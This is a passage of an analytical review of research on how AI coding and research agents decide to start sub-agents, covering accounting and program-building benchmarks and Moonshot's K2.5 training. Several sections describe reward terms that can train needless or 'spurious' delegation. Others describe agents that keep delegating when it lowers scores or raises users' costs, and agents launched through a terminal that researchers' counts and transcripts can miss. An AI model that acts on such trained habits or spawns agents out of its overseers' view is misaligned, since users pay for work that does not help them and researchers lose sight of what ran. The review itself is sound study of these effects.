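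Access to a terminal could change how often an agent delegates, even apart from letting it launch other agents. An agent that can write a script to search 200 files has less need for four sub-agents to read them, so it might delegate less. But commands can produce long output, which might lead it to delegate more. Anthropic lists running tests and processing log files among the most effective uses of sub-agents, since the output stays out of the main conversation. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. Measuring the net effect would require an experiment that varies terminal access and counts both kinds of delegation.

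### The undercount

Smyth and colleagues counted only calls to the sub-agent tool, so their figures would miss any agent started through a shell. A run that used both routes would still count as delegating. The error in the delegation rate comes only from runs that used the terminal alone:

true delegation rate = rate from tool calls + share of runs that delegated only through a terminal

Sonnet 5 called the sub-agent tool in 61 of its 100 neutral runs, and a terminal launch could have gone unnoticed in the other 39. If that happened in three of them, the true rate would be 64%, and it would still be correct to conclude that Sonnet 5 often delegates. Rates of zero are more sensitive to missed launches, since a single one in Opus 5's 100 runs would mean that the model did delegate. I expect the error to be small in Claude Code, where the sub-agent tool is easy to see and takes less effort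 to use than writing a command to start another program. The spawn count is less reliable than the rate because it would miss every agent started through a terminal, even in runs that also used the tool.

Researchers can check for missed launches by searching the commands in each transcript for the names of coding agents. They then need to read the matches, since a match could be a test or a request for help text. The search would miss an agent launched from inside a script, unless the script appears in the transcript. A log of every program that ran on the machine would be more complete.

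The second agent's own transcript may be missing or in an unexpected place. On 9 June, Anthropic fixed a bug that had stopped Claude Code from saving transcripts of sessions launched from a shell that had inherited its environment variables, the settings one program passes to the programs it starts. The bug probably affected sessions launched by another Claude Code session. Before the change of 3 November, an inner session on a self-hosted runner wrote to the outer session's transcript, so a researcher could mistake two agents for one. Now the inner session presumably has its own transcript, and someone who opens only the main agent's file would see a single shell command and its output.

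## Accounting tasks run by different models in one harness

Smyth and colleagues compared several models in Claude Code, but Anthropic makes both that harness and some of the models, and may have given one of its models a special instruction. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from seven companies in a harness that none of those companies built. The agents did accounting instead of programming, and the study was designed to rank models at that work, so it covers delegation only in a paragraph and a short appendix. But the agents read files, ran code and called tools in a loop, much as coding agents do. Their delegation rates ranged from 12% to 89%.

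### The tasks and the two harnesses

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests for AI models, built the benchmark with Ramp, which has an AI platform for accountants. The benchmark has 160 tasks, 16 for each of ten fictional companies at the end of a month. The agent receives a short request with no list of files and has to find and read an average of 7.5 files among the company's spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting records. In one published example, the agent has to check whether a law firm has correctly recorded the costs it paid on behalf of clients. Meta's Muse-Spark-1.1 made 41 tool calls, including a Python script that searched the ledger. It still missed $23,500 of misclassified fees because it never opened the document that contained the relevant rule.

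A separate model grades the final answer against a list of pass/fail criteria, 13.7 per task on average. The score is the percentage of criteria met, averaged over three runs of each task.

Benchek and colleagues ranked the models in the Loop Harness, in which a single agent works with 91 tools until it gives an answer. The Ramp Harness has the same 91 tools and 11 more for managing the run, including some for sub-agents. Its sub-agents work in parallel with the main agent and can use only read-only tools. Both harnesses allow 5 million tokens and 500 steps per run. If the tokens run out, the Ramp Harness cancels any sub-agents still working.

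The ranking covers nine models with eight runs per task, or 11,520 runs in all. The comparison of the two harnesses covers eight models with three runs per task, or up to 480 runs per model in each harness. GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model without a Ramp run, which could have shown whether it delegates in a harness without OpenAI's rule.

### The missing system prompt

Benchek and colleagues don't print the system prompt of the Ramp Harness, so it isn't clear whether the prompt encourages delegation, merely permits it or doesn't mention it. They also don't print the descriptions of the sub-agent tools. Mercor has put Archipelago, the software in which the harness runs, on GitHub, and both texts may be there. The paper does include part of a prompt from the Loop Harness, which also runs in Archipelago. This excerpt includes the model's token budget and an instruction to explain its reasoning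 before each tool call. It doesn't mention delegation, but the Loop Harness has no sub-agents.

Without seeing the prompt, readers can't treat Claude Fable 5's 89% as a rate of unprompted delegation, because a line such as "use sub-agents to read files in parallel" could have raised the rate for every model. The differences between models are more informative than the rates. The paper implies, but doesn't state, that all eight models received the same prompt. If they did, the prompt alone can't explain why one model delegated in 89% of its runs and another in 12%. It could still have widened the gap, since some models may follow such an instruction more readily than others.

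### Delegation rates and spawn counts

The table combines the delegation figures with each model's scores in the two harnesses. Benchek and colleagues give some delegation figures only as a range for a group of models.

| Model | Delegation rate | Sub-agents per task | Score, Loop to Ramp | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 | 56.4% to 55.6% | −0.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69–89%, close to Fable 5 | 2.3–3.2 | 42.7% to 43.2% | +0.5 |
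| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 | 48.0% to 50.4% | +2.4 |
| Grok-4.5 | 69% | 2.3–3.2 | 40.8% to 48.3% | +7.5 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | 37.0% to 37.5% | +0.5 |
| Muse-Spark-1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | 52.6% to 49.8% | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 | 32.4% to 33.7% | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 | 24.4% to 25.3% | +0.9 |

In the runs that delegated, Fable 5 started about 5.5 sub-agents on average (4.9 ÷ 0.89). For Gemini and Qwen, the figure is between 1.5 and 3.3. Fable 5 was about seven times as likely to delegate as these two models, but when it did, it started only about two to four times as many sub-agents.

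Benchek and colleagues give confidence intervals for the spawn counts but not the delegation rates. For Fable 5, the 95% interval is 4.5 to 5.3 sub-agents per task. To compute the intervals, they drew 160 tasks at random from the original 160, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the mean, repeating both steps 10,000 times. The interval shows how much the count might change with a different set of similar tasks, but not with a different prompt or harness. It may be somewhat too narrow because the 16 tasks about one company share many files and aren't fully independent.

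Even if the three runs of each task always went the same way, so that each model's 480 runs counted as only 160 independent ones, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way for a delegation rate of 89% and about 8 points for a rate of 40%. The four heavy delegators are at least 29 points above the other four models, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The models ran at different effort levels, which might have affected how much they delegated. Fable 5, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 ran at "max", and all three delegated heavily. Kimi and Gemini ran at "high" and delegated much less. Grok-4.5 also ran at "high" but delegated in 69% of runs, so effort can't be the whole explanation, and one company's "high" may not match another's. Still, part of the difference between Fable 5 and Gemini could disappear if both ran at comparable effort.

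A lack of room in the context window doesn't explain the pattern. Kimi's window holds 256,000 tokens and Fable 5's holds a million, yet Kimi delegated far less often.

### From unchanged scores to preference

Benchek and colleagues conclude that heavy delegation comes from "model preference rather than performance gains". Their reason is that the models that delegate most don't benefit most. Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 had the highest delegation rates, but their scores changed by less than a point between the harnesses.

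Only Grok-4.5 had a gain that was still significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers made 16 comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction tightens the threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the differences that pass it are false alarms. Grok's gain of 7.5 points passed easily, with an interval from 5.0 to 10.2. A gain for Opus 4.8 and a loss for Muse-Spark-1.1 were significant only before the correction.

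The scores don't rule out a modest benefit from delegation. The four heavy delegators gained 2.4 points on average and the other four gained nothing. Most of that difference is due to Grok; the other three heavy delegators gained 0.7 points on average. With only eight models, a real benefit of a point or two would be hard to tell from noise.

A larger problem is that the two harnesses differ in more than sub-agents. The Ramp Harness also blocks repeated identical tool calls, checks the details of each call before executing it and limits each agent to the tools it needs. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, describe the comparison as a test of the harness, which is a fair description of what it can show. For each model:

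change in score = effect of sub-agents + effect of everything else that differs

Fable 5's change of −0.8 could mean that neither the sub-agents nor the other differences had much effect. It could also mean that sub-agents added three points and the other differences took away almost four. Gemini and Qwen rarely delegated, and their scores rose by about a point, which suggests that the other differences have a small effect on them. But blocking repeated calls helps only a model that repeats itself, so the effect on Grok could be much larger, and Grok's gain might not come from sub-agents at all. Running the Ramp Harness with only the sub-agent tools removed would show how much the sub-agents contribute.

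The tasks also left little room for sub-agents to help. A sub-agent in the Ramp Harness can only read, so it helps most when the main agent would otherwise miss something in the files. Benchek and colleagues classified 24 failures by Fable 5 and found that 19 were reasoning errors and only three were failures to gather information. Even if Fable 5's sub-agents had read the files perfectly, its score might barely have changed. The sub-agents may have saved time or tokens, but the researchers don't compare the harnesses on either.

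Reading matters more in other kinds of work. When Smyth and colleagues ordered agents to use sub-agents in file reviews, the mean share of files read rose from 86.9% to 97.3%. A model could learn to delegate on tasks like these, where delegation helps, and then keep doing so on accounting tasks without any benefit. If such habits come from training, "preference" and "performance gains" aren't really competing explanations, because past gains would have produced the preference. The unchanged scores are evidence that Fable 5 doesn't limit delegation to tasks where it improves the answer, but they don't show how the model came to delegate so much.

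*MS-Eval* (2026), a delegation benchmark, would test the idea more directly. Its designers marked in advance which sub-agents each task calls for. They count missed delegations separately from unnecessary ones and compare the results with those of an agent working alone. If Fable 5 had a high rate of unnecessary delegation on such a test, that would be much better evidence of a habit than a flat score, though the measure depends on the designers being right about when a sub-agent is needed.

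### Ability and fixed traits

A model might delegate rarely because it is bad at using sub-agents and has learned to avoid them, rather than because it has little inclination to use them. *The Harness Effect* (2026) compares six models in another shared harness and finds that only the two strongest delegate reliably, with delegation scores of 0.86 and 0.85. Gemini 3.1 scored 0.70 and GLM 5.1 scored 0.58.

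The accounting results fit this explanation at the extremes but poorly in between. Fable 5 has the highest score and the highest delegation rate, while Gemini and Qwen are lowest on both. But Muse-Spark-1.1 has the second-highest score in the Loop Harness and delegates in at most 40% of its runs. GLM-5.2 delegates far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although GLM-5.2's predecessor was less reliable at delegating than Gemini 3.1. Ability may explain some of the low rates, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking.

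The phrase "model trait", which Benchek and colleagues also use, suggests something that a model carries from one setting to another. The evidence for that is weaker. Fable 5 delegated in 44% of the file reviews in Claude Code, about half its rate in the accounting runs. The gap was larger for Grok. Grok-4.5 delegated in 69% of the accounting runs, while its successor, Grok 4.6, delegated in 5% of the file reviews. The versions, harnesses and tasks all differ, so this doesn't prove that Grok's tendency changed, but the accounting figure would have been a very poor predictor of the file-review figure.

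*Singularity-Bench* (2026) had agents build a server that runs an AI model, and graded the server by the income it would earn. When sub-agents were allowed but not required, neither Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol nor Claude Code with Opus 5.5 started any. GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly reminded itself not to use sub-agents unless asked, which closely matches OpenAI's default rule for Codex. Yet Opus 5.5 had delegated on hard programming tasks when Lyu and colleagues allowed it to. The accounting study is good evidence that models differ under the same conditions, but a model's delegation rate in one harness is a poor guide to its rate in another.

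### Task difficulty and spending limits

Benchek and colleagues don't break down delegation by task difficulty or type. All their tasks are hard, because they chose companies whose tasks three leading models had scored poorly on. For 58% of the tasks, no model reached a full solution in any run. If agents delegate more on hard tasks, the same models would delegate less often on everyday bookkeeping than they did here.

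*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) analyses 354 runs of each of several coding agents with sub-agents enabled and finds that the agents generally started more sub-agents on harder tasks. The increase was statistically significant in only some of the 30 comparisons, and it was largest on the benchmark with the longest tasks. The structure of the task also mattered. Agents differed too. Codex usually ran few sub-agents at once, with an average peak of 1.21 to 3.00.

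The accounting runs could be used to test whether the amount of reading affects delegation. Nine of the ten companies require between 6.0 and 8.4 files per task, and the tenth requires 14.1. If agents create sub-agents to divide the reading, they should delegate more for the tenth company. Researchers with the transcripts could check this without rerunning the tasks, although that company might also differ from the others in other ways.

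There are no delegation rates by spending limit either. Benchek and colleagues varied the budget from $1 to $50 per task for five models, but only in the Loop Harness, where sub-agents weren't available. A larger budget raised scores, most of all for Fable 5, which went from 11.8% to 55.2%. But within a fixed budget, models often scored lower on the tasks where they spent more, probably because hard tasks use more tokens and still go badly. Runs with sub-agents could score lower than runs without them for the same reason, even if the sub-agents helped.

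Newer models may behave differently from those tested in July. By late November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* had 100 tasks and a top score of 71.5%, but it still ranked models in the Loop Harness and gave no figures on delegation.

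## Building whole programs with permission to delegate

Every task in the accounting study was hard, so its delegation rates can't show whether difficulty leads an agent to delegate. Lyu and colleagues tested whether sub-agents improve a program, using tasks at three levels of difficulty. Their results bear on whether hard tasks make sub-agents more useful, and on the separate question of whether hard tasks make agents create more of them.

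### Two benchmarks and a permission sentence

The tasks come from two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent receives a written specification of a Python library and has to write the library from scratch. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a working program and its documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. It can run the original, called the reference program, on any input and compare the results with its own program's. NL2Repo provides no reference program. Both benchmarks hide their tests, so the agent has to judge when it has finished. Lyu and colleagues used the share of hidden tests passed as the score.

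They drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark: ten easy, ten medium and ten hard. Both benchmarks rate difficulty mainly by the length of the original source code, so "hard" roughly means "large".

In the single-agent setup, one agent received only the benchmark's task. The other setup added the permission sentence to the prompt; without it, Codex forbids sub-agents. The main agent could then start any number of sub-agents, with up to 20 running at once. Each run ended when the agent declared the task finished, or after four hours. Lyu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol by default and repeated the ProgramBench comparison with two successors, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

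### Spawn counts by difficulty

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in every run with permission, starting a median of 7 to 10 sub-agents depending on the benchmark and the sub-agents' model. Because it delegated on every task, easy or hard, the delegation rate can't show whether difficulty affects the decision to delegate. Only the number of sub-agents it started could show an effect of difficulty. Lyu and colleagues don't average this number by difficulty, but they list it for some individual ProgramBench tasks, with one run per task.

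| Model and harness | Sub-agents on hard tasks | Sub-agents on easy and medium tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 3 to 5, mean 3.9 (7 tasks) | 2 to 3, mean 2.8 (8 tasks) |
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 1 to 13, mean 7.2 (5 tasks) | 0 to 2, mean 1.0 (5 tasks) |

GPT-6.1 Sol used four or more sub-agents on five tasks, all of which were among the seven hard ones. If difficulty made no difference, this would happen by chance 0.7% of the time. Difficulty therefore probably has an effect, but it adds about one sub-agent. The increase is much larger with Opus 5.5. Opus also delegated on all five hard tasks but only three of the others, although a split like that would happen by chance 22% of the time.

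It's unclear whether the models were responding to a program's size or its difficulty, because a large program usually has more parts that separate agents can work on and also tends to be harder to get right. On quinn, a networking library and one of the hard tasks, Opus passed 98.3% of the tests when working alone and started only one sub-agent when allowed to delegate. It started 6, 12 and 13 sub-agents on the three tasks where it scored below 80% alone. That suggests it was responding to actual difficulty rather than size, but it also started four on jsonschema, where it scored 99.2% alone.

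The type of task also seems to affect whether Opus delegates. Opus delegated on all ten NL2Repo tasks it received, including markupsafe, a library it could complete perfectly by itself for about $1. Yet it started no sub-agents on elfcat, a ProgramBench task that cost about $8 to complete alone. Perhaps Opus delegated on the NL2Repo tasks to get a second opinion, because it had no reference program to check against, but this is only a guess.

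*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* covers many more runs and found that agents created more sub-agents on harder tasks, with a mean of 6.7 on easy tasks, 7.5 on medium ones and 15.8 on hard ones. Most of that increase comes from LoopsBench, a benchmark of long development projects made up of dependent stages, which accounted for 15% of the hard tasks and 63% of the sub-agents created on them. Without LoopsBench, the means work out to about 6.3 for easy tasks and 6.9 for hard ones. The experimenters also switched on product modes built for heavy delegation, such as Claude Code's ultracode, which may explain some of the sub-agents on easy tasks.

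Within single benchmarks, the number of sub-agents rose significantly in only two cases, Claude Code on ProgramBench (from 10.7 to 22.1 to 31.3) and Codex on bug fixes. The ProgramBench result agrees with the counts for Opus 5.5, although the experiment used its predecessor, Opus 5. The evidence therefore supports the view that agents tend to create more sub-agents on some kinds of hard task, mainly large ones, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

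The number of sub-agents can also mislead when the size of each one's job changes. On the sixteen hard ProgramBench tasks that Lyu and colleagues studied more closely, GPT-5.6 Sol started a median of 12 sub-agents and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol a median of four. But GPT-5.6 Sol's sub-agents almost always just ran the reference program and reported what it did. In one set of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol started 331 sub-agents, and only two of them wrote any code for the product. On four hard tasks where Lyu and colleagues traced the code's authorship, GPT-6.1 Sol's sub-agents wrote 42% to 72% of the final lines.

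GPT-5.6 Sol was not told to divide the work this way, but its arrangement resembles the one Yan (2026) recommends in *Multi-Agents*. Yan, whose company Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, advises having one agent write all the code while others contribute information or criticism, because agents that write in parallel make conflicting choices about style and edge cases.

### The same permission in Claude Code

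Lyu and colleagues also gave the permission sentence to four models in Claude Code 2.1.283 on two hard tasks. The tasks were delta, a program that displays differences between files, and solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language. The agents had two hours for each run.

| Model | delta | solar |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 4 to 6 sub-agents per run, 3 runs | 4 per run, 3 runs |
| GLM-5.3 | 4, 1 run | None, 1 run |
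| Grok 4.6 | None, 2 runs | None, 2 runs |
| MiniMax-M3 | None, 2 runs | None, 1 run |

The harness, sentence and tasks were the same for all four, so the difference between Opus and Grok seems to come from the model. But the samples are tiny. Grok didn't delegate in any of its four runs, which would happen 13% of the time even if its true delegation rate were 40%.

Grok's zeros may also have come from the wording of the prompt. Lyu and colleagues had reworded the sentence to name Claude Code's sub-agent tool, but they used its old name, Task, instead of Agent. When a prompt named the Agent tool, Grok delegated three times, each time to explore. Grok may have failed to match the old name to the available tool, while Opus succeeded. Or the new prompt may have sounded more like a request. Either way, the zeros are weaker evidence that Grok is reluctant to delegate than they first appear.

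The number of sub-agents Opus started varied widely even when it was building the same program. On delta, it started six in a run it could end when it chose, four to six when it had two hours, and 28 in its only run with a four-hour limit. The longer budget may have encouraged more delegation, but with only one such run, the difference could also be chance. Any effect of difficulty on spawn counts has to be judged against this variation.

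### A few points for about three times the cost

On the random ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised the mean score by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points and multiplied the cost by about three.

| Model | Score alone | Score with sub-agents | Cost multiple | Median gain, hard tasks | Median gain, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
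| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |

More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's mean gain comes from one program, hush, where the single agent scored 13.0% and the main agent with sub-agents scored 87.7%. The median gain over all tasks was 1.5 points. On NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.9 points at 3.8 times the cost.

A user with a fixed budget would usually do better with one agent. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest working alone at every budget up to about $23, four times what it normally spent. When Lyu and colleagues had it delegate to the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored about two points lower on both benchmarks than it did alone and still cost more. Sub-agents shortened the average NL2Repo run from 27 minutes to 19, but ProgramBench runs took about 40 minutes with or without them.

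These gains are small compared with the variation between identical runs. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same task with the same setup differed by about 7 points on average. Lyu and colleagues made the whole comparison twice with this model, and on 10 of the 30 tasks sub-agents raised the score in one comparison and lowered it in the other. On quinn, the gain was 1.0 point in one comparison and 28.4 in the other. On ripsecrets, a program that searches code for passwords, the result went from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 15.7.

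Averaging over 30 tasks removes only some of this noise. If the differences between identical runs followed a bell curve, the mean gain from one comparison would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Very large swings like those on quinn make the true margin wider. The measured gain was 1.2 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. Pooling both comparisons gives better evidence of a real gain, because scores were then higher with sub-agents on 22 tasks and lower on 8. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

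How the gain varies with task difficulty is less clear. On ProgramBench the median gain was larger on hard tasks with all three models, but by only 0.3 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. On NL2Repo the median gain was smaller on hard tasks, at 1.1 points compared with 3.3 on the rest. Lyu and colleagues suggest that sub-agents help on hard tasks mainly by making extra checks, which need a reference program.

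### What one more sentence could do

To test that explanation, Lyu and colleagues examined how single agents stop. On atlas, a tool for managing database structures, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone stopped with about 47% of the hidden tests passing, while runs with sub-agents reached 77%. They read the final steps of 17 single-agent runs on seven hard tasks. Each run stopped right after one of the agent's own checks passed, and some of those checks were very narrow. On skeema, another database tool, the agent never connected to a working database.

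They then added one sentence to the single agent's prompt, instructing it to try all the reference program's commands, options and input formats before writing any code, record the results, and check its own program against them before finishing. They compared this with using sub-agents on sixteen hard ProgramBench tasks.

| Model | Score alone | Mean gain from sub-agents (median) | Mean gain from the sentence (median) |
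|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 (4.9) | 6.7 (1.3) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 (6.7) | 0.8 (2.5) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 (3.1) | −1.5 (−0.8) |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence produced about three quarters of the mean gain that sub-agents did. It raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for sub-agents. But the median gain from the sentence was much smaller, because five tasks account for all of its mean gain. On those five, scores rose by an average of 20 points with the sentence and 19 with sub-agents. On the other ten tasks with a score for both, scores rose by 3.5 points with sub-agents and did not rise with the sentence. So the sentence can fully replace sub-agents on some hard programs, but it doesn't help on most.

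The measurements of checking only partly support this explanation. Lyu and colleagues counted commands that ran both the reference program and the agent's own on the same input. The median was 15 for the single agent, 24 with the added sentence, and only 17 with sub-agents, even though the setup with sub-agents scored highest. GPT-5.6 Sol's sub-agents may have helped by learning what the reference program does. This count would miss that work if they ran only the reference program.

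Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found something similar with their own harness in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They told a main agent to delegate only at certain stages of ProgramBench tasks. Using sub-agents only to explore the reference program and plan raised the score as much as using them at every stage, at half the cost.

Unlike Lyu and colleagues, Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks. Their agents ran at medium reasoning effort, and a single agent made only about 20 tool calls per task, so it may have left even simple programs unfinished. Lyu and colleagues' single agents ran at higher effort and scored above 90% on many of the smaller programs. Both results would make sense if sub-agents help when a single agent stops with plenty left to fix, whatever the task's official difficulty.

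That would also explain why the mean gain from sub-agents fell to 2.8 points with GPT-6.1 Sol. Working alone, this model ran for 67 minutes on average, twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 17 points higher. But the decline depends heavily on which hard tasks are counted. On the ten drawn at random, the median gain rose from about 2 points to 8.4. The mean gain fell from 15 points to about 3 on the other six, which include four of the five tasks where the added sentence had helped GPT-5.6 Sol so much. The newer model seems to have closed the gap where skipped checks had caused it, while sub-agents still helped on other tasks for some other reason.

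The added sentence has been less useful outside Codex and ProgramBench. It didn't raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on four hard tasks in dsh, DeepSeek's open-source harness, although the model stopped about as early there as in Codex. Lyu and colleagues ran only single agents in dsh, so those runs don't show how often the model delegates. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, they instead told the agent to check every example in the specification, and its score fell on all four.

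### Fresh sessions and separate modules

Lyu and colleagues looked for other reasons in runs of up to 20 hours on three hard tasks. They told the main agent to use sub-agents aggressively, so the results concern only how useful the sub-agents were.

One candidate is the empty conversation a sub-agent starts with. It helped most on delta, a program GPT-6.1 Sol had already worked on for eight hours. Lyu and colleagues then let one copy continue and started two fresh sessions from the same code. In the next hour, the continuing session made 55 comparisons with the reference program, 52 of them about syntax highlighting, and passed no new tests. The fresh sessions went back to the manual, tried many features, and passed 19 and 48 more tests. A single agent gets this benefit without delegating when its conversation is cleared.

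Sub-agents also tend to divide the code into more files. Yang and colleagues had found that models working on ProgramBench favour single-file programs. GPT-5.6 Sol put all 7,728 lines in one file when working alone on delta, whereas the run with sub-agents produced 22 files and scored 8.7 points higher at equal cost. The link between separate files and higher scores is tentative, because Lyu and colleagues didn't vary the file structure by itself and only delta showed a clear advantage from using sub-agents with both models they tested.

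Dividing the work didn't protect the program from careless edits to shared code. On solar, the main agent added a check that wrongly rejected every program with an import line, then tested it 27 times on one-line programs that could not reveal the mistake. That run scored 46.0% after four hours, compared with 61.4% for a single agent. Coordination also gets harder with more agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents merged a smaller share of proposed code changes as groups grew from 10 to 80.

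### Usefulness without delegation, and delegation without usefulness

If agents delegated because sub-agents were useful, they should delegate more where delegation helps more. This holds on LoopsBench, where the agents in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* created the most sub-agents and their test scores improved by an average of 4.3 points. On RepoZero, where agents translate much smaller programs into another language, delegation lowered the scores by 8.3 points.

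In bug fixing, Codex created more sub-agents for harder bugs, but it solved 71 of 100 whether or not sub-agents were available. Claude Code solved 83 alone and only 59 in its delegation mode. Each agent attempted each bug once per mode, but a drop of 24 is too large to attribute to ordinary variation. Claude Code's main agent still started sub-agents even though they made its results worse.

Opus 5.5's runs on NL2Repo fit the same pattern. The model delegated on all ten tasks, but Lyu and colleagues found that it scored 94.4% alone and 90.5% with sub-agents. One task accounts for the loss, and the scores on the other nine were practically equal. By contrast, sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on atlas by almost 30 points, but in Codex it never started one without the permission sentence.

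An agent also cannot directly measure whether delegation helps. It receives the sub-agents' reports, but it has no version of the program written alone for comparison, and it gets no score from the hidden tests. Even the researchers needed dozens of paired runs to detect a gain of a few points. If a model delegates more on tasks where sub-agents help, it must be relying on cues available early in the run, such as the size of the program or the number of separate commands.

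## Models trained and programs written to create sub-agents

Developers can make an agent respond to such cues by training the model to delegate, or by writing a rule into the harness that starts sub-agents whenever a request looks complicated. Either way, a user who never mentioned sub-agents may see them appear and assume that the model came up with the idea. The best-documented examples come from web research and general question answering, but the same methods should work on code.

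### How Moonshot trained K2.5

In January 2026 the company Moonshot AI released K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". The main agent uses one tool to create a sub-agent, writing its name and system prompt, and another to give it a job. The model therefore chooses the roles and how to divide the work. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the company's Kimi Team, explains how Moonshot trained the model to delegate.

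Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task several times and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. The training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in above-average attempts. Moonshot trained only the main agent this way. The sub-agents ran on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the training treated their reports like any other tool result. Training both together would have made it hard to assign credit, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which sub-agents did their jobs well.

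The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the main agent solved the task. The first, r_parallel, rewards it for starting sub-agents. Moonshot added r_parallel to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the main agent ends up doing all the work itself. A model that is still bad at delegating probably gets worse results when it delegates, so rewarding results alone could train it to stop delegating before it has learned to do it well.

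Rewarding the main agent for starting sub-agents can cause the opposite failure, in which it starts many of them without dividing the work meaningfully. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. The middle term, r_finish, counters it by rewarding jobs that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot gradually lowered λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the result.

Moonshot prints the formula without values for λ₁ and λ₂, but made-up numbers show what the first term does. Suppose λ₁ is 0.2, r_parallel is 1 for an attempt with sub-agents and 0 for one without, and r_finish is ignored. The model attempts a task four times, twice with sub-agents, and succeeds every time. The rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.1. Training makes delegation more likely because the two attempts with sub-agents scored above the mean, even though delegating didn't improve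 the result. Once λ₁ has fallen to zero, all four attempts earn 1.0, and training makes delegation neither more nor less likely. A habit of needless delegation from early in training could therefore survive to the end, unless something else discouraged it.

### A limit that favours parallel work

Moonshot also changed how it counted the length of an attempt. Instead of adding up every agent's steps, it counted what it calls critical steps:

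critical steps = sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent in that stage)

An agent that has to read 40 documents, at one step each, and then write an answer needs 41 critical steps if it works alone. If it spends one step starting four sub-agents with ten documents each, it needs 1 + 10 + 1 = 12. If it splits the work unevenly, giving one sub-agent 37 documents and the other three one each, it needs 1 + 37 + 1 = 39. With a limit of 20 critical steps, only the agent that split the work evenly would finish.

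The training tasks included searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. A single agent would struggle to finish such tasks within its limits on steps and tool calls, so the model had a strong reason to delegate even though the prompts did not tell it to work in parallel.

Critical steps measure time rather than cost. In the example, the even split takes 42 steps in total, one more than working alone, and a user would pay for all of them. Sub-agents also have to read their instructions and write reports, so the real difference is larger. A model trained under this limit might learn to start sub-agents whenever they save time, even if they cost the user more.

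Both accuracy and the average amount of parallel work rose gradually during training, as one would expect if the training taught the model to delegate. But Moonshot doesn't report how often the model delegated before or after training, or compare this training with a version without the reward for starting sub-agents. The reward, the step limit and the choice of tasks all encourage delegation, and the published results don't show how much each contributes.

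### Other reasons K2.5 delegates

Moonshot's tests of K2.5 encouraged delegation too. The description of the tool that assigns jobs includes the advice to "launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible, to maximize performance", which is almost the same advice Willison found in Claude Code. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the main agent had at most 15 steps while each sub-agent had 100, so a main agent that did its own searching would have run out quickly. On Kimi's website, Agent Swarm is a separate mode from the ordinary K2.5 Agent, so users who choose it have in effect asked for sub-agents before they type anything.

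In one of Moonshot's own examples, a user asked K2.5 to analyse 32 recordings of a video game, 24 hours in all, and build a web page about them. The user didn't mention sub-agents, but the main agent started 32, one for each recording. In its reasoning, it cited an AGENTS.md file that recommended parallel sub-agents for videos of 25 megabytes or more, so this delegation wasn't spontaneous. It later started nine more to extract short clips, this time without citing the file. That second batch is slightly better evidence of a trained habit, although the file's advice was probably still in the agent's context.

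Sub-agents raised K2.5's score on BrowseComp from 60.6% to 78.4%. But a single agent that discarded its history when its context grew too long scored 74.9%, so about 14 of the 18 points could be gained without sub-agents. The clearer benefit was speed. On WideSearch, which tests gathering many facts at once, K2.5 reached the same scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast with sub-agents. Moonshot ran its main bug-fixing tests in a harness with no sub-agent tool, so those scores don't measure the effect of delegation on coding.

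The training doesn't seem to have made Kimi models delegate unusually often in every setting. In the accounting runs, the later Kimi-K2.7-Code delegated much less often than Claude Fable 5 or GLM-5.2. Moonshot may have trained that model differently, or frequent delegation may depend on features of Moonshot's own harness, such as tight step limits.

### From never to most of the time

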